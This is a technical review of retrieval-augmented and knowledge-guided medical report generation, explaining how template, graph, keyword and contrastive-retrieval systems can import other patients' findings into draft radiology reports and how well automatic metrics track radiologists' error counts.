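# Retrieval-augmented and knowledge-guided medical report generation, and how knowledge-base errors reach the report

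## How guided report writing works and how its output is scored

Automated medical report generation uses software to draft the text that a radiologist would otherwise write about one or more images, most often chest X-rays. A physician then checks the draft. Some systems write from the images alone. Others also receive guidance, which is any text, label or graph given to the writing model in addition to the images. Guidance comes from a knowledge base, a stored collection of past reports, sentence templates, key phrases or linked medical facts. If the knowledge base contains errors, or the system picks the wrong item from it, the draft can describe a disease that the patient does not have.

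*Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) lists the four parts of a report that the European Society of Radiology recommends: the clinical referral (why a doctor ordered the examination), the technique, the findings and the impression. The findings section describes everything the radiologist observed, including things nobody was looking for. The impression is a short conclusion that gives either a diagnosis or a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Generation systems try to write the findings and the impression, usually because there are too few radiologists to do it. *Automated radiology report generation* (Huang, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites Royal College of Radiologists figures that put the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% in 2023 and project 40% by 2028.

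### Why a system might need more than the image

Chest X-rays of different people look very similar, and an abnormality may take up only a small patch of the image. A model that misses the patch will report an abnormal case as normal. Sloan and colleagues point out that reports also share many sentences about normal anatomy, so a model that learns by imitating them can learn to describe normal findings fluently but overlook the few sentences that matter. Early systems also repeated phrases from their training reports in the wrong places.

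If a new X-ray resembles one that a radiologist has already described, the old report has the right vocabulary and quite possibly the right abnormality, so a system can use it to write the new report. Huang and colleagues trace this approach from early systems that returned a template or an old report to current hybrids that retrieve text and then write something new. There is some evidence that retrieval helps. In the comparison of published results in *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation*, RADAR, which combines a language model's own knowledge with retrieved information, ranked first on the largest public chest X-ray collection. However, that ranking is based largely on word overlap with reference reports, which is a poor guide to whether a report is right.

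### One X-ray through the chain

In an invented case, a woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Her X-ray shows a small amount of fluid around the left lung (a pleural effusion) and nothing else wrong.

Most of the work happened before the patient came in. Radiologists had written the source reports about other patients over several years. Engineers then extracted the findings or the impression from each report, removed stray headings and duplicates, and perhaps ran a program that reduced each report to labels or short phrases. Another program converted each item into an embedding and stored it in a searchable index. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image so that a computer can measure how similar it is to others.

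The retriever, the component that selects items from the knowledge base, computes an embedding for the woman's X-ray and returns the items closest to it, say three old reports. Two of them mention a left pleural effusion, and one of those two also mentions an enlarged heart. The system then combines this text with the image. The simplest designs paste the text into the instructions of the generator, the model that writes the report. The generator writes word by word, and each word depends on the image, the retrieved text and the words already written. A physician then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The signed report is an ordinary medical record and could become a source report for someone else's knowledge base.

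In research, the source reports usually come from one of two public collections. The larger, MIMIC-CXR, holds 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients from a single emergency department in Boston (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-CXR*, 2019). Patients have about 3.5 studies each, so many of the reports compare an image with an earlier one. The Indiana University collection, IU X-ray, is far smaller, with 3,955 reports and 7,470 images. It covers only outpatients, with one examination per patient. Sloan and colleagues note that its small size makes results vary a good deal between experiments, and that it has no official split into training and test cases. It was still the most popular data set in the work they reviewed.

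### Four faults, and where they get in

Entries in the knowledge base may be wrong because the radiologist's source report was wrong or because extraction introduced an error. Sloan and colleagues cite a discrepancy rate of 3–5% among radiologists. For extraction, *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an older rule-based labeller that recorded a fracture from the phrase "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture".

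A knowledge base can lack entries because its builders never collected the data or because they discarded some of it during extraction. An outpatient collection such as IU X-ray lacks the portable X-rays and central lines (tubes into a large vein) that are routine in hospital wards, so a retriever that uses it cannot return descriptions of them. Extraction with a 14-label scheme drops every finding that has no label.

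The enlarged heart in the invented case is a different kind of problem. The entry correctly describes another patient, so proofreading would not remove it. It becomes an error only when the system retrieves it for the wrong patient. References to prior exams, such as "unchanged", which compare an image with an earlier one, cause the same problem. Cleaning can help with these references, and CXR-PRO, a derivative of MIMIC-CXR, leaves them out.

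Last, the mix of cases may be skewed. This fault arises when the collection is assembled, but its effect appears at retrieval, where reports of common conditions displace those of rare ones. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* tabulates 248,263 MIMIC-CXR training images, of which 33.3% are labeled "no finding" and 2.8% "lung lesion". A retriever that cannot clearly identify the condition in an image will tend to return normal reports.

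### A simple decomposition

An unsupported finding is a finding in the generated report that is not supported by the radiologist's own report or, where a reader has checked the image, by the image. Xie, Schenck and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful AI in Medicine*, distinguish two cases. A draft may contradict the radiologist, for instance by describing a growing left effusion when the radiologist wrote that there was none. Or it may describe a right effusion when the radiologist mentioned only the left side, so nobody can tell from the text whether the right effusion is real.

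Consider a particular finding that is absent from the image. Let *r* be the chance that the retrieved text contains it anyway, *c* the copying rate (how often the generator writes the finding when the retrieved text contains it) and *g* the rate at which the generator invents it when the text does not. Then

P(unsupported finding) = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *g*

The equation is exact, since the retrieved text either contains the finding or it doesn't. The first term is the rate of retrieval-induced hallucination, meaning an unsupported finding that also appears in the retrieved text. With invented numbers, *r* = 0.10, *c* = 0.40 and *g* = 0.02 give 0.040 + 0.018, or 5.8%. If the same generator would invent the finding 3% of the time without guidance, guidance nearly doubles the error. With *c* and *g* unchanged, guidance would reduce the error only if the retriever brought in the false finding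 in fewer than about 2.6% of cases. Guidance can still reduce the error in practice, because retrieved text that lacks a finding may lower *g* well below the unguided rate.

Retrieving more reports also raises the chance that at least one contains the false finding. If each report has a 5% chance of containing it, and the chances are independent, the chance for five reports is 23%. In practice the chance probably grows more slowly, because reports retrieved together resemble one another.

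Counting how often a draft agrees with the retrieved text overestimates *c*, because some of that agreement isn't copying. A retriever tends to return effusion reports for X-rays that appear to show an effusion, and the generator might have written "effusion" for those images even without the retrieved text. A better test keeps the image fixed and changes the text. Omissions have a corresponding equation, in which the harmful event is retrieving text that lacks a finding the patient has.

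### Scoring a draft by hand

Researchers can rarely have radiologists read thousands of drafts, so they use software to compare each draft with the radiologist's own report, called the reference. Suppose the reference for the woman's X-ray reads, "The heart is normal. There is a small left pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax." (A pneumothorax is air around the lung.) Draft A says, "The heart is normal. There is no left pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax." It misses the effusion, which is the only abnormal finding. Draft B is correct but worded differently: "Cardiac silhouette unremarkable. Minor left pleural fluid. Pneumothorax absent."

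| Score | Draft A (wrong) | Draft B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the draft's words found in the reference | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0 | 1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

BLEU, the best-known word-overlap score, measures what share of the draft's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for drafts that are too short. Thirteen of Draft A's 14 words match, as do 11 of its 13 pairs of neighbouring words. The word "no" reverses the meaning of the sentence but lowers the score only about as much as a misspelling would. In a full-length report, with a dozen more sentences about normal anatomy, it would lower the score even less.

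CheXbert F1 compares the findings in two reports, whatever their wording. A labelling model marks each of 14 items (twelve abnormalities, medical devices and "no finding") in both reports as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, except that "no finding" can only be positive or not mentioned. F1 then combines the share of the draft's positive labels that are correct with the share of the reference's positive labels that the draft also has. The reference has one positive label, pleural effusion. Draft A is labelled "no finding" instead and scores 0, while Draft B has the same positive label as the reference and scores 1. A draft that reported a large effusion on the right would also score 1, because the labels don't record size or side.

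RadGraph F1 keeps more of the detail. It builds on the scheme from *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), in which a model marks words as anatomy or as observations (definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent) and links them by three relations: "modify", "located at" and "suggestive of". The reference has seven terms and four links. Draft A has six terms, and five match; "effusion" doesn't, because it is marked "definitely absent" in the draft but not in the reference. Two of the draft's three links match. The F1 is 0.77 for terms and 0.57 for links, and the average is 0.67. A looser version that ignored the present/absent marking would give 0.89. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that versions in use differ in how they judge a match when they collected the scores into one software package for *RadEval*. Draft B scores poorly because "fluid" doesn't count as a match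 for "effusion", or "minor" for "small".

According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, some researchers report CheXbert F1 over all 14 labels and others over five common ones, and they average in different ways, so two published figures may not be comparable. The labelling model also makes mistakes. Smit and colleagues measured its average agreement with expert labels at 0.798, close to a radiologist's 0.805, but its agreement was only 0.534 on "pleural other", a catch-all label.

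### Do the scores track radiologists?

The standard test is ReXVal, a set of 50 MIMIC-CXR studies with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists counted the errors in the candidates, which are real reports of other patients, chosen because they scored well on one of several automatic measures. The candidates therefore resemble a retriever's output more than a generator's.

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) reanalysed it in *RadRef*, comparing only reports for the same X-ray, because report length alone correlated with the radiologists' error counts at 0.55 across the whole set. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each score put in the same order as the radiologists, excluding ties. Random ordering would get 50%. CRIMSON is a newer score in which a language model looks for errors and weights them by clinical severity.

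| Score | False findings | Omissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 45.1 |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 |

BLEU-4 did no better than chance. RadGraph F1 was somewhat useful for false findings but not for omissions, while CheXbert F1 did better on omissions but was indistinguishable from chance on false findings. Results were worse on model-generated reports. Two radiologists marked 100 of these, and neither CheXbert F1 nor RadGraph F1 ranked them by false findings reliably better than chance for either radiologist. CRIMSON scored about 76% for both radiologists. The sample is small, and the radiologists did not agree especially well on false findings.

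The ranking of the scores also changes between test sets. On a different set of 100 report pairs, *RadOT-Eval* (2026) gives rank correlations with radiologists' total error counts of 0.49 for CheXbert, 0.29 for RadGraph F1 and 0.11 for BLEU-4. Xu and colleagues had radiologists annotate 624 candidate reports and found, pooling across patients, that higher CheXbert scores went with a slightly higher number of significant errors. *RadMatch* (2026), a newer score that compares reports finding by finding, had a correlation with radiologists of 0.79 on ReXVal and 0.52 on a harder expert set. A gain of a few points in CheXbert F1 is therefore weak evidence that a system invents fewer diseases, and direct counts by human readers deserve more weight even when the samples are small.

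All of these scores are also limited by gaps in the reference. If the radiologist and the draft both leave out a fracture, comparing the two texts cannot reveal it, as Schwartz and colleagues observe. A score for the finished report also cannot separate *r* from *c*. Separating them requires examining the retriever's output and then checking what the generator did with it. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care, most of them about answering clinical questions and only 24 about writing summaries or reports. Of the 157, 47 evaluated the retriever separately and 41 checked whether the output was faithful to the retrieved evidence. Human raters took part in 94, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Testing was entirely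 offline in 140 studies, with no trial in a clinical workflow, and only nine studies looked at how the system handled conflicting evidence.

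## Templates, findings databases and knowledge graphs

The simplest knowledge base is a list of sentences. Radiologists reuse so much wording that a few dozen stored sentences can cover much of an ordinary chest X-ray report. Other systems store a table of numbers learned during training, a graph of medical facts, a list of keywords, or phrases tied to one location on an image. The type of knowledge base affects which of the four faults is most harmful: wrong entries, missing entries, correct entries retrieved for the wrong patient, or a skewed mix of cases.

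### Stored sentences

HRGR-Agent (2018) writes a report one sentence at a time. For each sentence, it either picks a template from a database or uses a generator to write a new sentence word by word. Its developers compiled the database by hand, filtering sentences from the training reports. In *Radiology Report Generation with a Learned Knowledge Base and Multi-modal Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) object that someone has to repeat this work for every new group of diseases.

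HRGR-Agent used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, to learn when to use a template. The reward was CIDEr, a word-overlap score that gives extra weight to rare phrases. In *Knowledge-driven Encode, Retrieve, Paraphrase for Medical Image Report Generation*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2019) reported that it reached a CIDEr of 0.343 on IU X-ray, against 0.297 for the best of four general image-captioning models, although the systems used different image features. Its obvious weakness is missing templates, because a finding without one depends entirely on the generator. These overall scores don't separate findings with a template from those without one.

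The same group's next system, KERP, first estimates from the image how likely each abnormality on a fixed list is, with 80 abnormalities for IU X-ray and 155 for CX-CHR, a private collection of Chinese health-check reports. It then selects a sequence of templates to match. To make the templates, the researchers gathered frequent sentences about each abnormality, grouped those with the same meaning by hand and kept the most common sentence in each group. This gave 87 templates for IU X-ray and 362 for CX-CHR. Finally, a generator paraphrases the selected templates using the encoded abnormality list, without direct access to the image.

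| Collection and score | Templates alone | After paraphrasing | Best captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CX-CHR, CIDEr | 0.817 | 2.850 | 1.589 |
| CX-CHR, BLEU-1 | 0.609 | 0.673 | 0.593 |
| IU X-ray, CIDEr | 0.318 | 0.280 | 0.297 |
| IU X-ray, BLEU-1 | 0.455 | 0.482 | 0.224 |

On CX-CHR, the templates alone had about half the CIDEr of a captioning model, and paraphrasing them more than tripled their score. Li and colleagues attribute this to wording, since the CX-CHR templates were short and meant to cover many abnormalities, so they did not read like radiologists' sentences. On IU X-ray, the templates alone did about as well as the paraphrased text, and slightly better on CIDEr. The poor CX-CHR score therefore isn't evidence that the templates named the wrong diseases.

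KERP's main weakness is that it can choose a template that does not fit the patient. Its abnormality estimates had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.686 on IU X-ray and 0.760 on CX-CHR. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to an image with the abnormality than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Li and colleagues trained the generator on the system's own template choices so that it would learn to correct them, and they argue that the choices therefore need not be very accurate. They did not count how often the generator corrected a wrong template. Crowd workers preferred KERP's reports to a baseline system's by 57% to 24% on IU X-ray, but they compared texts and did not check the X-rays.

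MedWriter (2021) needs no hand-made templates because it retrieves from the training reports. It finds whole reports that match the image, then sentences that plausibly follow what it has already written, and passes both to the generator. This makes the text coherent but also lets an early mistake spread. If the first sentence describes an effusion from another patient's report, the next search will favour sentences that usually follow a mention of an effusion.

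### A memory learned during training

Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid manual curation altogether. Their knowledge base is a matrix of numbers, *M*, that starts out almost empty, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At each training step *t*, the model compares the matrix with the embeddings of the radiologists' reports and adds what it finds:

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + normalised update from the reports

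After training, the matrix stays fixed. For a new X-ray, the system uses the image features to look up the relevant parts of the matrix and passes the result to the generator along with those features. BLEU-4 was slightly higher than for the best earlier system in the comparison, at 0.111 against 0.109 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.174 against 0.169 on IU X-ray.

A wrong template is easy to find and delete, but a wrong report used to train this matrix affects many of its numbers, and removing its influence would probably require retraining. Skew is a more immediate problem, because most of the sentences that shape the matrix describe normal anatomy. Yang and colleagues therefore added training that ties the image features to the report and its disease labels, so that the matrix would retain more about abnormalities. When they removed one component at a time, they found that both the matrix and the added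 training improved the reports, though average scores can't show whether the rare findings benefited.

### Graphs of medical facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of terms with a relation between them. RadGraph, the scoring scheme, does this for a single report, whereas a graph that serves as guidance usually holds general medical facts. For the invented patient with a small left pleural effusion and a normal heart, the relevant part might look like this:

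| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | located in | Pleural space |
| Blunted costophrenic angle | suggestive of | Pleural effusion |
| Pleural effusion | associated with | Heart failure |
| Heart failure | associated with | Enlarged heart |

The costophrenic angle, the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm, looks rounded when fluid collects there. If the system detects the effusion and looks up everything one link away, it gets a location, a typical sign and a common cause. If it looks two links away, it also gets "enlarged heart". Every row in the table is true, but this patient's heart is normal, so a generator that treats the lookup as a description of the patient will report an abnormality that isn't there. Even an error-free graph can therefore cause the wrong-patient fault.

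A graph can also carry skew. KERP links its abnormalities in a graph, and the strength of each link is

0.9 × (how often the two appear together in training reports) + 0.1 × (a weight computed by the model)

With hypothetical values of 0.40 and 0.05, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the link has a strength of 0.365. If the second value fell to zero, the strength would still be 0.36. The links therefore mostly reproduce patterns in the training collection, whatever the image shows. Li and colleagues report no results for other weights.

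For *CliQ-RRG*, Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026) used software to extract a graph from about 5,000 PubMed abstracts on chest imaging. The software identified diseases, body parts and findings, removed near-duplicates and attached a disease label to each fact. The paper doesn't mention a physician checking the graph, and two of its three sample paths suggest that a check would help. The first, "pleural effusion → manifestation of → costophrenic angle blunting", is backwards if read literally, because the blunting is a sign of the effusion. The second is "opacity → located in → left lower lobe". This may be true of patients in some abstract, but opacities occur all over the lungs, and the path would give the generator a location unrelated to the image.

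CliQ-RRG first drafts a report from the image and a set of predicted disease labels. It then ranks the terms in the graph by their similarity to the draft, with a bonus for terms whose disease the classifier predicted. It follows links up to two steps from the ten top-ranked terms, writes out the paths as text and appends them to the draft. A language model turns the result into yes-or-no questions with answers and a short summary. Because the search depends on the draft, a false effusion in the draft retrieves facts about effusions, which make the mistake look better supported. The classifier had an F1 of only 0.505, so wrong labels must enter the search fairly often.

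Adding the graph raised CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 0.553 to 0.610. Raghaw and colleagues tested one source of irrelevant facts, the number of steps. F1 was 0.589 with one step, 0.610 with two and 0.595 with three, and they attribute the drop at three steps to irrelevant anatomical associations. Corrupting up to 30% of the disease labels used in training cut RadGraph F1 for the question-and-answer output from 0.325 to 0.256, but they did not corrupt the graph itself.

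A senior radiologist compared 500 of the question-and-answer pairs with the reference reports and found two hallucinations (0.4%). Each pair covers a single question, so the rate for a whole report would be higher. The radiologist also rated 31 pairs as "clinically acceptable" though imperfect, and these included six missing findings and one finding on the wrong side.

Safari, Dong and colleagues (2026) took a ready-made graph for *GraphRAG-Rad*. PrimeKG combines 20 biomedical resources into 129,375 terms and about four million links. The system converts a chest CT image into an embedding and retrieves the 20 terms with the closest embeddings, together with any links among them. The generator receives these as numbers mixed with the image features:

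mixture = *m* × image features + (1 − *m*) × graph features

The model computes *m*, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each case.

In the experiments, BLEU-4 was 0.625 with the retrieved graph, 0.535 with no graph and 0.512 with a random graph used as a control, so irrelevant knowledge was slightly worse than none. The evidence is thin because the test set had 109 images, the whole collection centres on COVID-19, and the experiments included no clinical score.

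Safari and colleagues describe the mixing step as a hallucination check. In one of their cases, the image features suggested a normal scan because of poor contrast, but the graph pointed to an infection. The value of *m* fell to 0.25, favouring the graph, which was apparently correct. With a healthy patient, though, the same behaviour would produce a false finding of infection. The graph is also not an independent check, because the system uses the same image to retrieve its terms. Even *m* = 1 would not remove the graph's influence, because an earlier step has already blended the retrieved terms into the image features.

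Safari and colleagues also acknowledge that the system cannot retrieve a condition that PrimeKG lacks. They say that *m* rises to 0.85 for rare anomalies outside the graph, which would be the right response, but they give no error rate for such cases.

### Keywords that filter retrieved reports

CEMRAG (Soda, Salmè and colleagues, 2026) is designed to address the wrong-patient fault directly. It retrieves three old reports and adds five keywords that should describe the new image. The prompt instructs the generator to prioritize sentences that contain a keyword. In the invented case, a retrieved report mentions both a pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. If the keywords include "pleural effusion" but nothing about the heart, the generator should include the effusion and leave out the enlarged heart.

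The keywords come from the 200 commonest two-word phrases in the training reports, which software collected after removing stopwords and common acronyms. To choose among them, the system looks for a small set of phrases whose embeddings add up to roughly the embedding of the image. Formally, it finds non-negative weights *α* that minimise

‖*Cα* − *v*‖² + 2*λ*‖*α*‖₁

Here *v* is the image embedding and each column of *C* is the embedding of one phrase. The first term measures how badly the phrases reproduce the image embedding, and the second penalises using many phrases. The five phrases with the largest weights become the keywords.

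Only 31.3% of these keywords appeared in the radiologist's report. Some of the others may have been correct but worded differently. Even so, keywords this inaccurate can't filter much, and they added little on MIMIC-CXR. Without fine-tuning, a medical vision-language model had a CheXbert F1 of 0.255 from the image alone, 0.498 with retrieved reports and 0.502 with reports and keywords. After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.470, 0.477 and 0.488. The keywords helped more on IU X-ray, where the system retrieved reports from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR. There, they raised the fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.468 to 0.501.

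Soda and colleagues examined the effect of wrong keywords, but only in individual cases. In one, the keywords "moderate cardiomegaly" and "monitoring support" led the model to report an enlarged heart and a feeding tube that the radiologist had not described. In another, three of the five keywords were wrong, including "since prior", which refers to an earlier exam. Only one of the three visibly affected the report, perhaps because the retrieved reports did not support the others. The model also ignored some correct keywords.

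A list of the 200 most common phrases leaves out rare findings. Soda and colleagues accepted this narrower coverage because longer lists, of up to 1,000 phrases, gave less accurate keywords. Macro-F1, which counts every label equally however rare it is, rose from 0.287 to 0.301 when they added keywords to retrieval in the fine-tuned model. The score doesn't reflect the lost coverage, because a finding outside the 14 CheXbert labels would not affect it.

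### Phrases for each lesion

A report covers the entire chest, so most of it may be unrelated to the abnormality that made the two images look alike. *AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two databases, both built by software from MIMIC-CXR. One holds complete reports with automatic disease labels. To build the other, a detector draws boxes around lesions in the training images, and rules match each box to a sentence in the report. A wrong match puts a wrong entry in the database.

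Few X-rays have hand-drawn boxes, so the detector also trains on its own predictions for 112,425 other images. The system uses anatomy to discard predictions in impossible places, such as an enlarged heart outside the heart's outline. The detector remains weak, with a mean average precision of 21.2 out of 100.

For a new image, the generator receives the image features, one complete report, three phrases for each detected lesion and a list of findings. The search for the complete report first tries to match the list exactly. If no stored report does, it accepts one that has all the listed findings and possibly others, which is how somebody else's enlarged heart could get in. Zhang and colleagues added the components one by one:

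| Components so far | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected lesions only | 0.543 | 0.139 |
| Plus one complete report | 0.548 | 0.145 |
| Plus phrases for each lesion | 0.526 | 0.221 |
| Plus a vote among similar cases | 0.582 | 0.226 |
| Plus image features and fine-tuning | 0.630 | 0.352 |

The retrieved phrases made the text more like a radiologist's in its details, but the diagnoses became less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text introduced a stylistic bias. Alternatively, phrases retrieved for false detections may have made those detections more likely to reach the report. The results in the table are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

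The vote is meant to recover findings that the detector missed. It adds any finding shared by at least seven of the ten most similar training images. Across the test set, this added 1,087 correct findings and a net 625 false ones. The proportion of additions that were correct was 69% for pleural effusion, 33% for fractures and lung lesions, and 25% for consolidation.

This is the clearest measurement of skew among these systems, and simple arithmetic explains part of it. If each of a patient's ten neighbours independently has a 70% chance of sharing one of the patient's findings, at least seven will share it in 65% of cases. If the chance is 30%, as it might be for a rarer finding, the figure drops to about 1%. The vote will therefore recover few rare findings, and those it does add are more often wrong in Zhang and colleagues' breakdown by label.

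### An example from pathology

The same methods work on other kinds of image. *Histopathology Image Report Generation by Vision Language Model with Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes PathGenIC, which generates reports from microscope slides of tissue. Its knowledge base comes from 6,152 training slides with their reports, in 32 disease categories. For a new slide, the generator receives the most similar slides and their reports, plus two kinds of text written by GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. The first is a "guideline" for the likely disease category, which summarises how training reports in that category look and is unrelated to professional guidelines. The second is advice on improving a draft, based on mistakes that an earlier version of the system made on similar slides.

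Adding the retrieved case produced most of the improvement in BLEU-4, raising it from 0.178 to 0.193. Then adding the guideline brought it to 0.195, and adding the advice brought it to 0.196. With all three, a separate score for matching medical terms rose from 0.445 to 0.462.

PathGenIC chooses the guideline by a majority vote among the three most similar slides, so a wrong vote would supply the conventions for a different cancer. Liu and colleagues tested this indirectly by changing the number of slides. With five, BLEU-4 fell to 0.192, which they attribute to noise. They also examined a good and a bad report on kidney cancer. Both had the right guideline, and the bad one's main problem was missing information.

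One of their printed examples gives a tumour's greatest diameter as 5.5 cm, where the pathologist wrote 4.5 cm. The example doesn't show where the wrong number came from. Pathologists usually measure a tumour on the removed organ, before they cut the thin section that goes on the slide. If a system copies such a measurement from another patient's report, it can do little to check the number against the slide image.

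## Matching images to reports by contrastive alignment

PathGenIC, CEMRAG and most other systems that retrieve text for an image need to measure how well the two match. The usual method is contrastive alignment, which trains a model to give an image and its own report similar embeddings, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. It requires no manual labels, because a hospital archive already pairs each image with a report. CLIP, a general model trained on web images and their captions, popularized the method, and radiology researchers adopted it largely unchanged.

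### How the training works

The model has one encoder that turns an image into an embedding and another that does the same for a report. At each training step, it compares every image with every report in a batch of *B* image-report pairs by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch of 128 pairs gives 16,384 similarities, of which 128 belong to true pairs.

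The system then turns the similarities into probabilities. For image *i*, the probability of report *j* is

*p*ᵢ(*j*) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / *τ*) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ / *τ*)

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all reports in the batch, and *τ* is the temperature, which controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. The loss for image *i* is −log *p*ᵢ(*i*), which shrinks as the image's own report becomes more probable. A second loss compares each report with all the images in the same way. The symmetric loss is the average of the two over the batch, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce it.

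Suppose a batch contains three reports, and the X-ray of the woman with the small left effusion has a similarity of 0.95 with her own report, and 0.94 and 0.93 with the other two.

| Temperature | Own report | Second report | Third report | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.001 |

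At a temperature of 1, the reports receive nearly equal probabilities, whereas at 0.001 a similarity gap of 0.01 gives the closer report nearly all the probability. The order of the reports is the same in every row, so changing the temperature after training would not change which report the retriever returns. The 66.5% depends on which other reports are in the batch, so it is not the probability that the report is medically correct. Without the second report, the same similarities would give 88%.

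### False mismatches

Now suppose the second report, which belongs to another patient, also describes a small left effusion and a normal heart. It fits the woman's X-ray, but the loss treats it as a mismatch. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect on training in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss pushes the score of the woman's own report up with a strength of 0.335 (1 minus 0.665) and pushes the score of the second report, which a retriever should also find, down with a strength of 0.245. If the training target gave each of the two correct reports a probability of 0.5, the loss would instead push the second report's score up with a strength of 0.255.

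False mismatches are common because most reports are largely normal. In a toy batch of ten reports, eight normal and two with an enlarged heart, 58 of the 90 supposed mismatches are false. Gao and colleagues counted false mismatches in real MIMIC-CXR batches of 128, using CheXbert labels to decide whether a sentence was true of another patient's image. A sentence denying lung opacity was true of 84.9 of the other 127 images on average, or 67%. The average was 13.7 images for a sentence reporting an opacity and 2.1 for one reporting a fracture. Even two false mismatches can matter for a rare finding, because the model has few examples to learn from.

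If *m* reports fit an image equally well, a model that used only the findings could give the patient's own report a probability of at most 1/*m*, and its loss could not fall below log *m*. With two such reports, this minimum is 0.69. The loss in the example is 0.41, so the model must be using something besides the findings to tell the two patients apart. It could be the radiologist's wording in the report, or a pacemaker or border marker in the image.

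Gao and colleagues found signs of this in a model trained on whole MIMIC-CXR reports. Its AUC on 14 labels peaked at 0.661 and then fell to 0.601, even though the training loss kept improving. An ordinary classifier with the same image encoder showed no such decline. For a phrase about an enlarged heart, the best-matching point in the image lay in the correct region in 39.4% of cases at the AUC peak but in only 21.3% by the end of training, when the heatmaps had drifted from the heart to markers and devices. Two patients may therefore get a high similarity score because they have the same kind of pacemaker or because both had a portable X-ray in bed. Similarity also predicted harm poorly in experiments that supplied wrong reports.

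Larger batches worsened the results, although they help when CLIP trains on web pictures. With 1,024 pairs per batch, the model learned almost nothing. Both problems also appeared when the researchers replaced the X-rays with pictures of coloured shapes and the reports with descriptions of those shapes. This is good evidence that overlapping descriptions can cause the problems without anything peculiar to medical images.

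CorLIP, the remedy from Gao and colleagues, counts a text as a match if its statements agree with the findings in the image's own report. When they trained on single sentences, AUC peaked at 0.816 and ended at 0.814, compared with 0.682 and 0.665 for the standard loss. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because they used CheXbert-style labels both to correct the training and to test the result. A version using a different set of 30 findings peaked at 0.758 but did better on X-rays from other collections. They tested classification and localisation but not report generation, so the effect on draft reports is unknown.

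Correcting whole reports is harder than correcting sentences. A report that shares four of its five findings with the image gets partial credit, but a single score doesn't identify which finding was wrong. Also, if the labels do not record side, a left effusion and a right effusion count as a match, and training does less to separate them.

According to *SCCL-DT* (2026), some other systems handle suspected false mismatches by building their targets from medical knowledge, and others by using the similarity between reports to reweight pairs. SCCL-DT itself leaves suspect pairs out of the comparison without declaring them matches. *Bootstrapping Chest CT Image Understanding by Distilling Knowledge from X-ray Expert Models* (2024) found the same problem in CT, where some images in a random sample of ten pairs fitted several other patients' reports. Aligning each organ separately makes the problem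 worse because it greatly increases the number of normal samples, according to *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training* (2025).

### The older retrieval systems

*Retrieval-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Endo, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes CXR-RePaiR, a system that retrieves text instead of generating it. It ranks a large collection of old reports by their similarity to the new X-ray and returns the nearest report or a selection of sentences. Its average F1 on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset it had not trained on, was 0.352, better than earlier systems. With a compressed version of the report collection, it gave similar results and produced reports 70% faster than the best generator.

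When CXR-RePaiR returns a whole report, the copying rate *c* is 1 and the invention rate *g* is 0, so every false finding in the draft comes from another patient's report. The rate of unsupported findings therefore equals *r*, the rate at which false findings occur in the retrieved text. CXR-RePaiR's successor, CXR-ReDonE, used reports without references to earlier exams and, as *LaB-RAG* (2024) notes, also replaced CLIP with ALBEF, a model that combines contrastive alignment with other training tasks.

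X-REM, from 2023, compares images with reports using an image-text matching score instead of cosine similarity. To produce the score, a model processes the image and the report together and estimates whether they match. Cosine similarity compares embeddings that were computed separately, so a detail that either encoder discarded can't affect the result. The joint model can pick up a mismatch in one detail, such as the side of an effusion, but it has to run for every pair, which is slow for a large collection. X-REM also uses clinical labels to judge whether a report matches an image, so a report from another patient with the same findings need not count as wrong.

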